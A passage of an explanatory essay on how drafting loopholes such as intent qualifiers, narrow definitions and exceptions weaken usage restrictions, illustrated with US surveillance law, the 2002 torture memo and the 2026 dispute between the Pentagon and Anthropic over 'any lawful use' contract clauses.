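# How drafting loopholes weaken negotiated limits on the use of AI

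## What a usage restriction consists of and where its wording can fail

A usage restriction is a term in a contract, company policy, law or treaty that forbids or limits certain uses of a technology. AI companies put such terms in the agreements their customers accept. A red line is a use that a party says it will never permit, whether or not a binding text requires it to refuse. The difference between the two became the subject of a public dispute in 2026, when the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has used the name Department of War since September 2025) pressed AI companies to accept contracts allowing any lawful use of their systems.

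A loophole is a use that the wording permits even though most readers would assume it is forbidden. Some loopholes are accidents, but negotiators leave others in on purpose, occasionally because a vague phrase was the only one both sides would sign.

### The parts of a restriction

A reader can analyze a restriction by asking whom it binds, what act it forbids, how it defines the terms for that act, whether the actor must have intended it, and what exceptions apply. The reader can also ask whether any of the content comes from other texts, which text prevails if two conflict, who decides what the words mean, how anyone would notice a breach, and what would happen next.

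Suppose a company licenses an AI system to a government ministry, and the contract has one sentence on the subject:

> The system shall not be used for mass surveillance.

The sentence is vague but very broad. It has no exceptions. It also names no actor, so the Ministry is responsible for anyone it gives access to the system. The Ministry's lawyers then ask for changes.

Rewording a restriction to name the actor can create a loophole, even if the change looks like tidying up. Under the wording "The Ministry shall not use the system for mass surveillance," the Ministry can give the police a login, and the police, who did not sign the agreement, can do the surveillance.

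The next element is the act that the restriction prohibits. Suppose "use the system for" is changed to "use the system to collect data for". The Ministry can then buy a year of phone location records from a data broker and have the system work out who visited which clinic. This does not breach the restriction, because the system did not collect the records.

The lawyers then offer a definition, which the company may welcome because nobody had settled what "mass" meant. They define mass surveillance as "continuous monitoring of the communications of more than one million people". A single search through everybody's messages is not continuous, location records are not communications, and monitoring 900,000 people falls below the threshold. All of these uses escape the ban through a definitional gap, which exists when a key term has no definition or has one narrower than its ordinary meaning.

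The lawyers then insert "intentionally" before "use". This is a mental-state qualifier, a word that limits a ban to acts done with a certain state of mind. The Ministry points the system at foreigners abroad and also collects the messages of two million citizens who wrote to them. Because it meant to watch the foreigners, the ban arguably doesn't cover the citizens' messages. Collecting one person's communications while officially targeting someone else is called incidental collection, and it has a long history in US surveillance law.

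The ban applies "except where national security requires it". This exception lets the Ministry monitor the whole population for a month after a bombing. If the company sought the ban because it was worried about national security programmes, the exception removes most of the protection it wanted.

Finally, the lawyers replace the definition with the phrase "as Ministry policy defines that term". This is incorporation by reference, in which a term takes its meaning from another text. The Ministry can rewrite its policy without telling the company, and it may then immediately pursue any use the new definition leaves out. An any-lawful-use clause goes further. It lets the customer use the system for every purpose the law allows, so the contract adds no limits beyond those in the law.

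The sentence has become:

> The Ministry shall not intentionally use the system to collect data for mass surveillance, as Ministry policy defines that term, except where national security requires it.

It still looks like a ban, and a press officer could quote the first half of it truthfully.

The other parts usually sit elsewhere in the document, so someone who reads only the quoted sentence will miss them. Suppose an annex lets the Ministry use the system "for all lawful purposes", and a precedence clause makes the annex prevail over the rest of the contract where they conflict. The contract then permits lawful mass surveillance, even if the company gets every word of its original sentence restored. Treaties can contain similar clauses. Under Article 30 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the general law on how states make, read and end treaties, a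 treaty whose terms make it subject to another gives way to it. A contract might also let the Ministry determine when national security is at stake. The Ministry's decision would then be enough to make a march against fuel prices a national security matter.

The terms on detection and consequences differ from the rest of the restriction because changing them permits no new use on paper. If the system runs on a closed network and the company has no logs and no right to inspect, the Ministry can break the restriction without the company knowing. If the company's only remedy is to request a meeting, it can do nothing more even when it discovers a forbidden use.

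The Ministry's lawyers could defend nearly all of this. Without "intentionally", one analyst's mistaken query might put the Ministry in breach. With a numerical limit, staff can check whether they are complying. The Ministry might not sign without an exception for emergencies, and a company that refuses every change may end up with no contract and so no restriction. The presence of a qualifier therefore proves little. The important questions are which uses it permits and whether both sides understood that it would permit them.

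### Breach, evasion, reinterpretation and repeal

The Ministry could end up watching the population with or without breaking the agreement, although people will tend to say it broke the agreement when the surveillance comes to light.

A breach is conduct that the text forbids on its accepted meaning. For example, the Ministry agreed to monitor no more than a million people and monitored five million. A breach entitles the other side to remedies. Under the Vienna Convention, for instance, a material breach of a treaty between two states allows the injured party to suspend or terminate it. A material breach is an unlawful repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose.

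Evasion keeps to the accepted meaning of a restriction but defeats its purpose, as when the Ministry sets up twelve separate programmes, each covering 900,000 people. Búzás (2017), in *Evading international law*, calls this bad-faith compliance, which looks like genuine compliance but can have the same effect as a violation. Remedies for breach are hard to use because the evader can cite the text in its defence. An anti-circumvention clause, which forbids arrangements whose purpose is to escape the restriction, is meant to make this kind of evasion a breach.

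A reinterpretation changes what a restriction means without changing its wording. For example, a lawyer at the Ministry writes a memo concluding that "monitoring" begins only when a human reads a message, so software may scan everything. Publicity doesn't always discourage this. Duroy, in *When intelligence accountability backfires*, argues that as their intelligence activities came to light, liberal democracies moved from keeping silent to offering legal justifications, which they have used to reshape the law around their preferred policies.

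Repeal and amendment openly change a restriction's wording. Under the Vienna Convention, states amend a treaty by agreement, and unless the treaty provides otherwise, a proposal to amend a multilateral treaty for all its parties must go to every contracting state. If a treaty has no exit clause but a state may still leave it, that state must give at least twelve months' notice. These procedures are slow and visible, which partly explains the appeal of reinterpreting the existing wording in a memo instead.

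Which category a case falls into depends on who is judging. The Ministry will call its memo a clarification, the company will call the scanning a breach, and each can maintain its description until somebody with authority rules on it. Some changes of meaning are legitimate. The law of treaties takes account of a new reading if all the parties come to share it. A reading is suspicious when one party adopts it alone, to its own benefit.

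### How courts read contracts and how states read treaties

American courts have fairly settled ways of reading contracts, which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, set down in its Restatement (Second) of Contracts. The Restatement has no legal force, but courts often cite it. Open Casebook's *Interpretation* reprints the main sections. Judges give words their generally prevailing meaning, except that technical terms get their technical meaning when the parties use them within the technical field. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, a contract for the sale of horsemeat scraps specifies "minimum 50% protein". Both parties know that the trade treats 49.5 per cent as 50, so scraps with 49.5 per cent protein meet the requirement. This way of reading terms is a risk for the company in the invented example. If intelligence agencies use "surveillance"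 more narrowly than newspapers do, the Ministry can argue for the agencies' meaning, and its argument is stronger if the company knew of that meaning.

Judges also read the document as a whole, along with the other writings in the same transaction, and prefer a reading that gives every term some effect. They give more weight to specific terms than to general ones, and more to separately negotiated terms than to standard ones. This helps a company that negotiated its own surveillance clause in an otherwise standard contract, at least if no precedence clause gives the standard terms priority. Courts also give great weight to conduct when one side performs repeatedly and the other knows about it, could object and doesn't. If a company knows that the Ministry has been stretching the clause for two years and keeps invoicing it without objecting, that conduct is evidence for the Ministry's reading.

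Under section 206 of the Restatement, reproduced in the online legal collection Trans-Lex, courts generally read ambiguous wording against the party who drafted it, but the rule has limited scope. In *Joyner v. Adams*, a 1987 North Carolina appeal included in Open Casebook, a landowner had leased property to a developer who would owe backdated extra rent if any of it was not ready by 30 September 1980. On that date, one lot had water and sewer lines but no building. The owner thought the clause required construction to have at least begun, while the developer thought it required lots fit to build on. The trial judge found that they had never agreed on the point, read the ambiguity against the developer as drafter, and awarded the owner $93,695.75.

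The appeals court reversed that award. Both sides knew the property business, they had bargained as equals and gone over this provision, and nothing showed that the developer had chosen the wording. The court sent the case back for findings on what each side knew of the other's meaning. The owner would win only if the developer knew or had reason to know what she meant, and she had no reason to know what he meant.

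The US Supreme Court also gave the drafter rule a low rank in *Lamps Plus v. Varela*, a five-to-four decision about arbitration. The American Law Institute's *SCOTUS Cites Contracts 2d in Lamps Plus v. Varela* (2019) reports the Court's holding that the rule applies only after a court finds that it cannot discern the parties' intent. Parties can also waive the rule in a sentence of boilerplate. An AI company and a defence ministry, each with its own lawyers, look much like the two sides in *Joyner*, so whoever wants to enforce an ambiguous ban will probably bear the risk of the ambiguity.

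How much a judge will hear about the negotiations is harder to predict. Some courts rely mainly on the contract's text, while others also consider the surrounding circumstances. Ghodoosi and Kastner (2024), in *Big Data on Contract Interpretation*, report a shift towards the text-centred approach. Counting courts by approach is risky, though, because scholars have classified the same states in opposite ways, as Cunningham (2018) points out in *Contract Interpretation 2.0*. Under either approach, an assurance given in a meeting is less reliable than wording in the clause.

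Articles 31 and 32 of the Vienna Convention set out the rules for interpreting treaties. A reader must proceed in good faith and give the terms their ordinary meaning in context and in the light of the treaty's "object and purpose". Context includes the preamble and annexes. The reader must also consider later agreements between the parties about the meaning, and later practice that shows they agree. Under Article 32, the negotiating record is a supplementary source that can confirm a reading, or settle the meaning where the text is ambiguous or obscure or leads to a manifestly absurd result. According to Aceris Law, a law firm, these rules are customary international law, which matters for states that never ratified the convention, such as the United States.

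Reading a treaty in light of its "object and purpose" helps prevent evasion. A government running twelve programmes of 900,000 people, for example, would struggle to show good faith. But purpose is most useful for choosing between possible meanings of the words, and is a much weaker reason to add a practice the negotiators left out. Often the parties have not accepted a court or tribunal, so each government interprets the treaty for itself, and its interpretation stands until the others object strongly enough. Treaty law is stricter than the invented contract in one respect, because Article 27 bars a state from using its domestic law to excuse a failure to perform. Negotiators who accept the phrase "in accordance with national law" give up some of that protection.

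### Sharp rules and open standards

Many of these drafting choices involve deciding how much to settle in advance. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, defines a rule as a law that gets its content before people act, and a standard as one that gets its content afterwards, from whoever judges the case. A list of substances that nobody may release into the water supply is a rule, while a ban on releasing "hazardous substances", with no list, is a standard. The difference is one of degree, since a law might list some substances and leave the rest open. Similarly, a posted speed limit is a rule, and a ban on driving at an "unreasonable" speed is a standard. Montana tried a reasonableness standard for speeding between 1995 and 1998 (Dickinson, 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*).

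Rules take more work to write, while standards take more work to interpret and apply, as Kaplow (1992) explains in *Rules Versus Standards*. People are also more likely to act as a rule's drafters wanted when they can easily find out how it applies to them. In the Ministry's contract, the undefined term "mass surveillance" is a standard and "more than one million people" is a rule. With the number, an analyst knows when to stop and an auditor can check compliance, but an evader also knows exactly how far they can go without breaking the rule.

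Rules also become outdated. Dickinson argues that when technology moves quickly, the expense of making rules keeps lawmakers from updating them, and that courts applying broad principles to known facts will usually respond better. His article argues at length against technology-specific legislation, which he thinks mostly does harm, but this point holds without the rest of his argument. The phrase "continuous monitoring," for example, was sensible when following a person took weeks, but it is nearly useless for restricting a system that can reconstruct a year of someone's movements in one query.

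The argument for standards depends on a judge hearing both sides and deciding how the standard applies. Disputes over classified contracts or treaties may never reach a court. The restricted party then interprets the standard itself, and the Ministry decides what counts as "mass surveillance". A precise rule with a gap might work better in that setting, because outsiders can at least see the gap.

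The cases that follow are US surveillance law, the Pentagon's AI contracts of 2026, AI companies' terms of service, international texts on AI, three groups of arms control treaties and the US export controls on AI chips. They include texts older than AI because most limits on AI are too new to have much history, while governments have operated under the older limits for decades and sometimes circumvented them.

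## US surveillance law and the words "intentionally", "relevant" and "collection"

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 is the main US statute on electronic spying for foreign intelligence. Congress passed it after a Senate investigation found that the intelligence agencies had for years opened Americans' mail, copied their telegrams and watched political activists. Under the original act, an agency that wanted to tap a telephone in the United States usually had to show the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the FISA Court), which sits in secret, that there was probable cause to believe the target was a foreign power or its agent. Congress and successive presidents have since authorized much broader surveillance, in wording meant to protect Americans. OpenAI's 2026 contract with the Pentagon cites some of these laws.

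### Section 702 and "intentionally target"

Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, lets the government obtain the emails, calls and other messages of foreigners abroad from US communications companies without a court order for each target. Instead, the FISA Court reviews the government's general procedures once a year.

Subsection (b) of the U.S. Code's *Procedures for targeting certain persons outside the United States* contains the limits that protect Americans. An acquisition "may not intentionally target" anyone "known at the time of acquisition" to be in the United States. It also may not intentionally target a US person abroad. A US person is a citizen, a permanent resident or, in most cases, a US company or association. The subsection bans reverse targeting, in which an agency targets a foreigner to get the messages of a particular person in the United States. An agency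 also may not intentionally acquire a message if it knows that the sender and all the recipients are in the country.

These limits depend on what the agency intends or knows, and most restrict whom it targets, not whose messages it obtains. The statute does not define "target", but the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, gives a working definition in its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). A target is a person, group or foreign power that the government is seeking information about and that uses a selector, such as a phone number or email address. An American who writes to that address is not a target.

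Suppose the National Security Agency (NSA) takes an interest in a shipping broker in Istanbul who arranges cargoes for a foreign government. The agency does not need to suspect him of a crime. An analyst records reasons to think that he is a foreigner living abroad and is likely to have or communicate foreign intelligence of a kind the court has approved. The broker's email provider then hands over his messages, including several years of correspondence with his sister, an American citizen in Ohio. The NSA has obtained her messages without breaking the limit on intentionally targeting Americans, because its target was her brother.

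This is called incidental collection. Despite the name, it happens routinely, because anyone who collects a person's mail also gets what other people wrote to them. Security officials may also value some of this material highly, since they would want to know about a foreign terrorist's American contacts.

An analyst can later search the stored messages for the sister's name or email address, which the statute calls a query. According to ODNI, a query must be reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence information, but the analyst doesn't need a warrant. The FBI can search only the material it receives, which comes from targets relevant to its own full national security investigations. Those targets made up about 3 per cent of the total in 2025. The FBI would therefore have the sister's messages only if her brother was relevant to one of those investigations. It could then read them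 without the probable cause it would need to tap her account directly.

The word "intentionally" applies when the NSA acquires the messages. An official who targets the broker to read his sister's messages breaks the law, but one who searches for her messages after the NSA has acquired them may be following it. Critics call the later search a "backdoor search".

The official figures, which ODNI publishes every year, show more foreign targets and far fewer FBI searches than a few years ago.

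| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign targets (estimate) | 268,590 | 291,824 | 349,823 |
| US-person search terms, FBI | 57,094 | 5,518 | 7,413 |
| US-person search terms, NSA, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center | 3,755 | 7,845 | 7,724 |

The FBI, whose reporting years run from December to November, counted 119,383 searches for Americans in 2022, according to *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, a government fact sheet. It had reported up to 3.4 million for 2021 under an older counting method. ODNI credits the lower numbers largely to technical controls, new policies and more cautious staff. The counting rules can lower or raise the total. Repeated searches for one name count once, but if a batch of fifty searches includes a single American, all fifty count. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal advocacy group, told Congress that the FBI had failed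 to track all its searches and that the true number may be much higher. ODNI gives no estimate of how many Americans' messages are in the databases.

Some searches broke the rules. The Brennan Center lists baseless searches for members of Congress, political protesters and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and quotes the FISA Court's description of the abuses as "persistent and widespread". Better compliance would have prevented these searches, but it would not prevent a properly approved search for the sister in Ohio.

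Congress tightened the rules in April 2024. FBI staff must now write down a reason and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer before searching for a US person, except in emergencies. The FBI also may not run searches "solely designed to find and extract evidence of criminal activity". "Solely" is another mental-state qualifier, so a search for both foreign intelligence and evidence of a crime is still allowed. One exception allows searches for evidence that the government must preserve or hand over in litigation, which can help defendants. The FBI used this exception for 1,081 searches in 2025, up from 113 the year before.

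The same act widened the range of businesses the government can compel to help. The definition now includes "any other service provider who has access to equipment" that carries or stores communications, or could do so, with exceptions for homes, hotels, restaurants and community facilities. It could plausibly cover a landlord whose office building contains a server room.

### The defence of Section 702 and its lapse in 2026

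The government's best argument is that no agency can spy on foreigners without sometimes acquiring Americans' messages, because it can't know in advance whom a target will write to. If the law forbade it to acquire any American's message, a target could escape surveillance by copying an American into every email. The House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Himes one page fact sheet on FISA Section 702* states that the programme captures information on a US person only when one of the 350,000 targets is talking to or about that person.

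Officials also point to the checks on the programme. The FISA Court can refuse a certification, and in February 2025 it refused one on drug trafficking because the NSA's and CIA's procedures lacked FISA's stricter test for information about US persons. Under that test, the information must be *necessary* to a foreign intelligence purpose, not merely related to one. The agencies added the wording and the court approved the certification in April. Minimization procedures, which the court also reviews, limit how agencies keep, use and share what they acquire. Reports usually replace an American's name with a phrase such as "a US person", and readers must show a need to learn the name. The Justice Department reviews the NSA's targeting decisions and must audit every FBI search for a US person within 180 days.

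Whether searches need a warrant is more contested. *Section 702*, by the think tank CSIS, compares a search with the FBI reading a suspect's tax return, which the government already holds lawfully. It also notes that the FISA Court has four times declined to treat an FBI query as a separate event under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. A federal district judge in Brooklyn disagreed in *United States v. Hasbajrami* in December 2024, and held that the FBI should have obtained a warrant for its searches in that case.

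The practical objection to requiring warrants has weakened since officials first made it. JURIST's *White House advisory board report calls for reforms to intelligence gathering procedures* (2023) quotes the President's advisers, who thought warrants impractical because there would be "too many requests to process". The FBI's latest annual count of searches was then 119,383. It has since fallen to 7,413, which looks manageable, although getting a warrant would still take time in an urgent case and many searches might never meet the standard of probable cause. The defence is therefore much stronger for the incidental collection than for the searches that follow it.

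Congress has always given Section 702 an end date. The 2024 extension was due to expire in April 2026. Congress postponed the deadline to 12 June, then let it pass. This lapse automatically repealed the section but left existing court orders in force until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The FISA Court had reportedly approved another year of surveillance in March. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites the Brennan Center's calculation that the last day of collection is 17 March 2027.

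As of 18 November 2026, Congress had not decided whether to renew Section 702 through the annual defence bill. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wanted a vote before the newly elected Congress took office because he expected "a very different 702" afterwards. Without a renewal, the government will generally need an order based on probable cause for each target it now reaches under the section.

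### Section 215 and "relevant to an authorized investigation"

Section 215 of the Patriot Act of 2001 let the FBI ask the FISA Court to order the production of business records and other "tangible things". From 2006 the records had to be "relevant to an authorized investigation (other than a threat assessment)". That year the court began ordering phone companies to give the NSA, every day, records of nearly all their customers' calls. The records showed the numbers, times and lengths of calls but not what anyone said.

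The government based this reading on the FBI's open investigations into terrorist groups, whose members might be phoning associates the FBI did not know about. To find them, an analyst would start from a suspicious number and trace its contacts, then the contacts of those contacts. The government argued that this works only with a complete set of records going back several years, so the whole set was relevant even though almost none of the individual records had anything to do with terrorism. Its lawyers added that "relevance" is a generous standard in comparable settings, as ZwillGen's *Second Circuit finds bulk telephony metadata collection program exceeds Patriot Act authority* recounts. Grand juries, for instance, can demand large files to find a few useful pages.

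Most Americans learned of the programme in June 2013, when *The Guardian* published an order leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued within days. Two district judges reached opposite conclusions that December, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *ACLU v. Clapper*. Judge William Pauley, who upheld the programme, emphasized the restrictions on the NSA's access to the records. Analysts needed a reasonable suspicion about a number before they could search for it. This was a real limit, but it applied to the use of records the government already had, whereas the word "relevant" was supposed to limit which records it got.

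The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, reversed Pauley's decision on 7 May 2015. Lynch wrote for the court in *ACLU et al v Clapper* that the programme exceeded what Congress had authorized. Ordinary subpoenas usually concern a particular person or company and a particular period. These orders covered every call through a provider for an indefinite time, as the opinion notes in a passage quoted on the surveillance blog emptywheel. The court also asked which investigation the records were relevant to. If it was counterterrorism in general, the words "authorized investigation" no longer limited anything. The judges did not decide whether the programme was constitutional.

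This reinterpretation lasted nine years partly because the FISA Court heard only the government's side and published nothing about it. An appeals court that heard both sides rejected the government's interpretation of the same words.

Section 215 briefly expired on 1 June 2015, as the ACLU notes, and Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act the next day. Under the act, the phone companies kept the records, and the government needed the FISA Court's authorization to obtain them, as the law firm Paul, Weiss explains. Each request also had to use a "specific selection term", such as a person or an account, to narrow what the government received. The NSA still received more than 534 million call records in 2017, including many duplicates, under orders covering 40 targets, because the act let it obtain the records of a target's contacts too. The NSA later shut the system down after repeated technical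 problems, and Section 215 lapsed in March 2020.

### Executive Order 12333 and "collection"

FISA doesn't cover all US surveillance. Its definition of electronic surveillance depends partly on where the interception happens, so the NSA can generally tap a cable abroad without the FISA Court's approval if it isn't targeting an American. President Reagan's Executive Order 12333 of 1981 governs much of the surveillance that FISA leaves out. Under the order, agencies may collect, keep and share information about US persons only according to procedures that the head of the agency sets and the Attorney General approves. The order incorporates these procedures by reference, and the executive branch writes both the order and the procedures.

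The geographical line made more sense when domestic calls stayed in the country. An email between two people in Ohio may now be backed up in a data centre in Ireland. In October 2013 *The Washington Post* reported, based on Snowden's documents, that the NSA and its British counterpart were copying data as it moved between Google's and Yahoo's data centres overseas. The NSA denied using the executive order to get around FISA. The Brennan Center has proposed bringing such surveillance under the FISA Court. By contrast, when Section 702 was about to lapse in June 2026, two Republican committee chairmen urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap, according to the Congressional Research Service.

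A 1982 regulation of the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, treated information as "collected" only once an employee had received it for use in official duties. Data acquired electronically counted as collected only "when it has been processed into intelligible form". An agency could therefore store a million unprocessed recordings of calls without having "collected" any of them under the regulation, so rules on collecting Americans' information would start to apply later than almost any reader would expect.

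In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data at all on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, and added "not wittingly". After the leaks he told an interviewer that he thought of collection as taking a book off a library shelf and opening it. That definition gave him a technical argument that his answer was true, but it is unclear how far it explains the answer, because he later said instead that he had not been thinking of the phone records programme.

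The US Department of Defense replaced its definition of "collection" in 2016. Information now counts as collected when a defence intelligence agency receives it, whether or not the agency keeps it. The exclusions are narrower and include data that only momentarily passes through an agency's computers and material that an employee looks at online without saving or using it. The new definition closes most of the old gap and is still workable, which suggests the department did not need the old wording to do its job.

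### Buying the data

An agency can also avoid many of these limits by buying information. Phone apps collect their users' locations, and data brokers assemble the records and sell them to customers that include government agencies. FISA regulates surveillance and orders to hand over records, so it doesn't cover purchases. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars phone and internet providers from volunteering customer records to the government in most circumstances, but it doesn't cover a broker that got similar records from a weather app.

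The Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of someone's location records from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it did not read that decision as requiring a warrant for commercially available data. Its staff had searched purchased location data from phones in the United States five times in two and a half years. In a letter released in January 2024, the NSA confirmed to Wyden that it buys records of internet traffic, including some about purely domestic communications. The Defense Department's 2016 manual makes such purchases easier by defining "publicly available" information to include anything the public can get "by subscription or purchase". That definition covers newspapers, but it also covers a year of someone's location records if a broker will sell them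 to anyone.

Officials argue that advertisers and foreign governments can buy the same records, so it would be strange to forbid only US agencies from doing so. That is a fair point about secrecy, but US agencies, unlike advertisers, can arrest people. The House of Representatives voted in April 2024 to require a court order for many of these purchases, but the Senate did not take up the bill. In November 2026, more than 25 civil society groups again asked Congress to close what they call the data broker loophole, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*.

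### "Specifically intended" in the torture statute

Words about intent can also weaken limits on graver acts than surveillance, such as torture. The United Nations Convention against Torture covers severe pain or suffering that an official "intentionally" inflicts for purposes such as obtaining information. When the US Senate consented to ratification in 1990, it recorded its understanding that the act must be "specifically intended" to cause such pain or suffering. Congress used the same phrase in the federal torture statute.

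On 1 August 2002 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions guide the rest of the executive branch, sent the White House a memo on that statute. Jay Bybee signed it and John Yoo drafted much of it. Under the memo's interpretation, physical pain was severe only if it was comparable to the pain of organ failure or death. The memo also held that an interrogator who knew his actions would cause severe pain still lacked specific intent if causing pain was not his objective. An interrogator who wanted information could nearly always say that his objective was to get it.

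Criminal law does distinguish between what someone aims at and what he merely expects, and the same distinction separates the broker in Istanbul from his sister. The memo also conceded that a jury could infer intent from the circumstances. But it still gave the people relying on it the assurance they wanted before they acted. A second memo of the same date approved waterboarding and other methods for Abu Zubaydah, a CIA prisoner, partly on the ground that the interrogators would not specifically intend severe pain. The CIA waterboarded him at least 83 times that month.

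The first memo leaked in June 2004, and Jack Goldsmith, who then led the office, withdrew it. A replacement memo that December rejected the comparison with organ failure and the narrow account of intent, and declined to define "specific intent" precisely. But its author, Daniel Levin, wrote in a footnote that the office's earlier conclusions about the treatment of detainees would have been the same under the new standard. In January 2009 President Obama ordered interrogators to stop relying on the department's legal opinions from those years.

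## The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" and how Anthropic and Google answered it

An any-lawful-use clause lets a customer use an AI system for anything the law doesn't prohibit, so any gap in the law is also a gap in the contract. If an agency may buy a year of phone location records, it may also use the system to work out which phones were at a protest. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon began asking Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, for such a clause. Anthropic would accept it only with two exceptions, and lost its Pentagon business over them. Google signed an agreement in April 2026, but its wording on surveillance and autonomous weapons binds the Pentagon to very little.

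### Two restrictions and a memorandum

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 they used special versions called Claude Gov through other contractors' platforms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling in one of the lawsuits that followed, describes the usage policy that the companies running those platforms accepted. The policy was looser than the one for ordinary customers and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it always "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

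Both phrases are standards, because somebody has to decide afterwards what counts as "mass", or how much human control stops a weapon from being autonomous. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), from its other lawsuit, describes the surveillance restriction sometimes as a ban on "mass surveillance of Americans" and sometimes as one on "domestic mass surveillance". The difference affects who is protected, since the first wording covers an American citizen living in Berlin but not a Korean student in Ohio, while the second covers the student but not the citizen.

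While these restrictions were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, after an 18-month review, and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Then, in September 2025, the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

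On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, made the demand general policy. In a memorandum on AI strategy, he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into "any DoW contract through which AI services are procured". He placed the order under a heading that rejected "Utopian Idealism" in favour of "Hard-Nosed Realism". After that, a Pentagon negotiator who gave Anthropic an exception would have been going against the Secretary's written instructions.

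Besides removing two bans, the clause ties the contract to the law on the day of use, so the permitted uses grow whenever Congress repeals a limit or a government lawyer finds a narrower reading of one. It also makes complaints harder. Anthropic would have to show that surveillance was illegal, whereas under the old policy it could object that its customer had broken a promise. Showing illegality can be slow, as the phone records programme ran for nine years before an appeals court ruled it illegal.

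### What the drafts said

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, traded emails and draft wording from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. The emails became public through the court file at the end of June, and The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) quotes several of them.

Amodei gave different reasons for the two restrictions. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill soldiers or civilians. A better model might remove that objection. His main complaint about surveillance concerned the law, which he thought was not written with AI in mind. In an email of 15 January, he explained his proposed guardrails in detail and said they were based on Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail and were not an attempt to second-guess the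 Pentagon on military operations.

Michael called the guardrails "just not workable" and offered Anthropic "one more chance to align on core principles". He also rejected Amodei's distinction between defensive and offensive weapons, saying the military did not recognize it. He had a point, since a system that shoots down missiles can often hit other targets. By 15 February, Amodei was writing that some of Anthropic's intent "may have gotten lost in the back and forth on legal language", according to Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026).

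Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He said that if Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

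The two sides disagree about what the Pentagon offered during those three days. A television interviewer told Amodei that the Pentagon claimed to have accepted both restrictions in principle. According to a transcript published by The Singju Post, Amodei replied that the Pentagon had sent wording that "appeared on the surface to meet our terms" but contained phrases such as "if the Pentagon deems it appropriate". Both accounts could be true, because a draft can include a ban and still let the party it restricts decide when the ban applies.

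Suppose the contract had said that the Pentagon would "limit the use of the system for mass surveillance of Americans as appropriate". The Pentagon would decide what was appropriate, so Anthropic could prove a breach only by showing that officials thought a limit was appropriate and then ignored it. Even an exception for national emergencies would be narrower, since an outsider could at least dispute whether there was an emergency. Government lawyers often write "as appropriate" because they can't foresee every case, and the Pentagon's may have meant nothing more by it, but the phrase would have had the same effect. Amodei also recalled wording that allowed anything "in line with laws", so the supposed exception to the any-lawful-use clause would itself have allowed any lawful use.

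On 26 February Amodei told Michael that the latest draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines", and he announced publicly that Anthropic could not accept the Pentagon's terms. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered that the company be designated a supply chain risk.

The two sides were still drafting on the morning of 4 March, when Michael sent Amodei updated contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Later that day Anthropic received Hegseth's formal letter of designation, dated 3 March. Many people at Anthropic or advising Amodei believed they had been "within inches" of a deal, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

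### The clause on bulk data

Amodei wrote in an internal memo, summarized by the news aggregator Coinlive, that in one of the last disputes of the talks the Pentagon proposed deleting a clause about acquiring and analysing data in bulk. If he is right, the Pentagon was willing to leave much of the other wording on surveillance alone.

The clause mattered because US surveillance law puts few limits on agencies buying data or analysing what they have bought. Once an agency holds a hundred million location records, people are protected mainly because nobody has time to go through them, and AI takes away that protection. In his public statement, reported by Fortune (2026), Amodei argued that AI can combine location records, browsing histories and social connections, each harmless alone, into a detailed picture of any American's life.

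Without the clause, a ban on "mass surveillance" might not cover bulk analysis of purchased records. The Pentagon could say that surveillance means intercepting messages or following people, and that sorting purchased records is analysis. The clause closed this gap by naming the practice. Deleting it could also have left Anthropic worse off than if nobody had proposed it, because a judge who read the negotiating drafts might infer that the parties had considered bulk analysis and decided to allow it.

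The Pentagon may have had ordinary reasons for wanting the clause removed. Analysts work with large datasets, and records about foreigners often come mixed with records about Americans. Depending on its exact wording, the clause might have barred Claude from analyzing a foreign airline's passenger lists because some of the passengers were American. Drafters can address that problem by limiting searches for Americans within a dataset, as the rules for Section 702 try to do, while allowing analysis of the rest.

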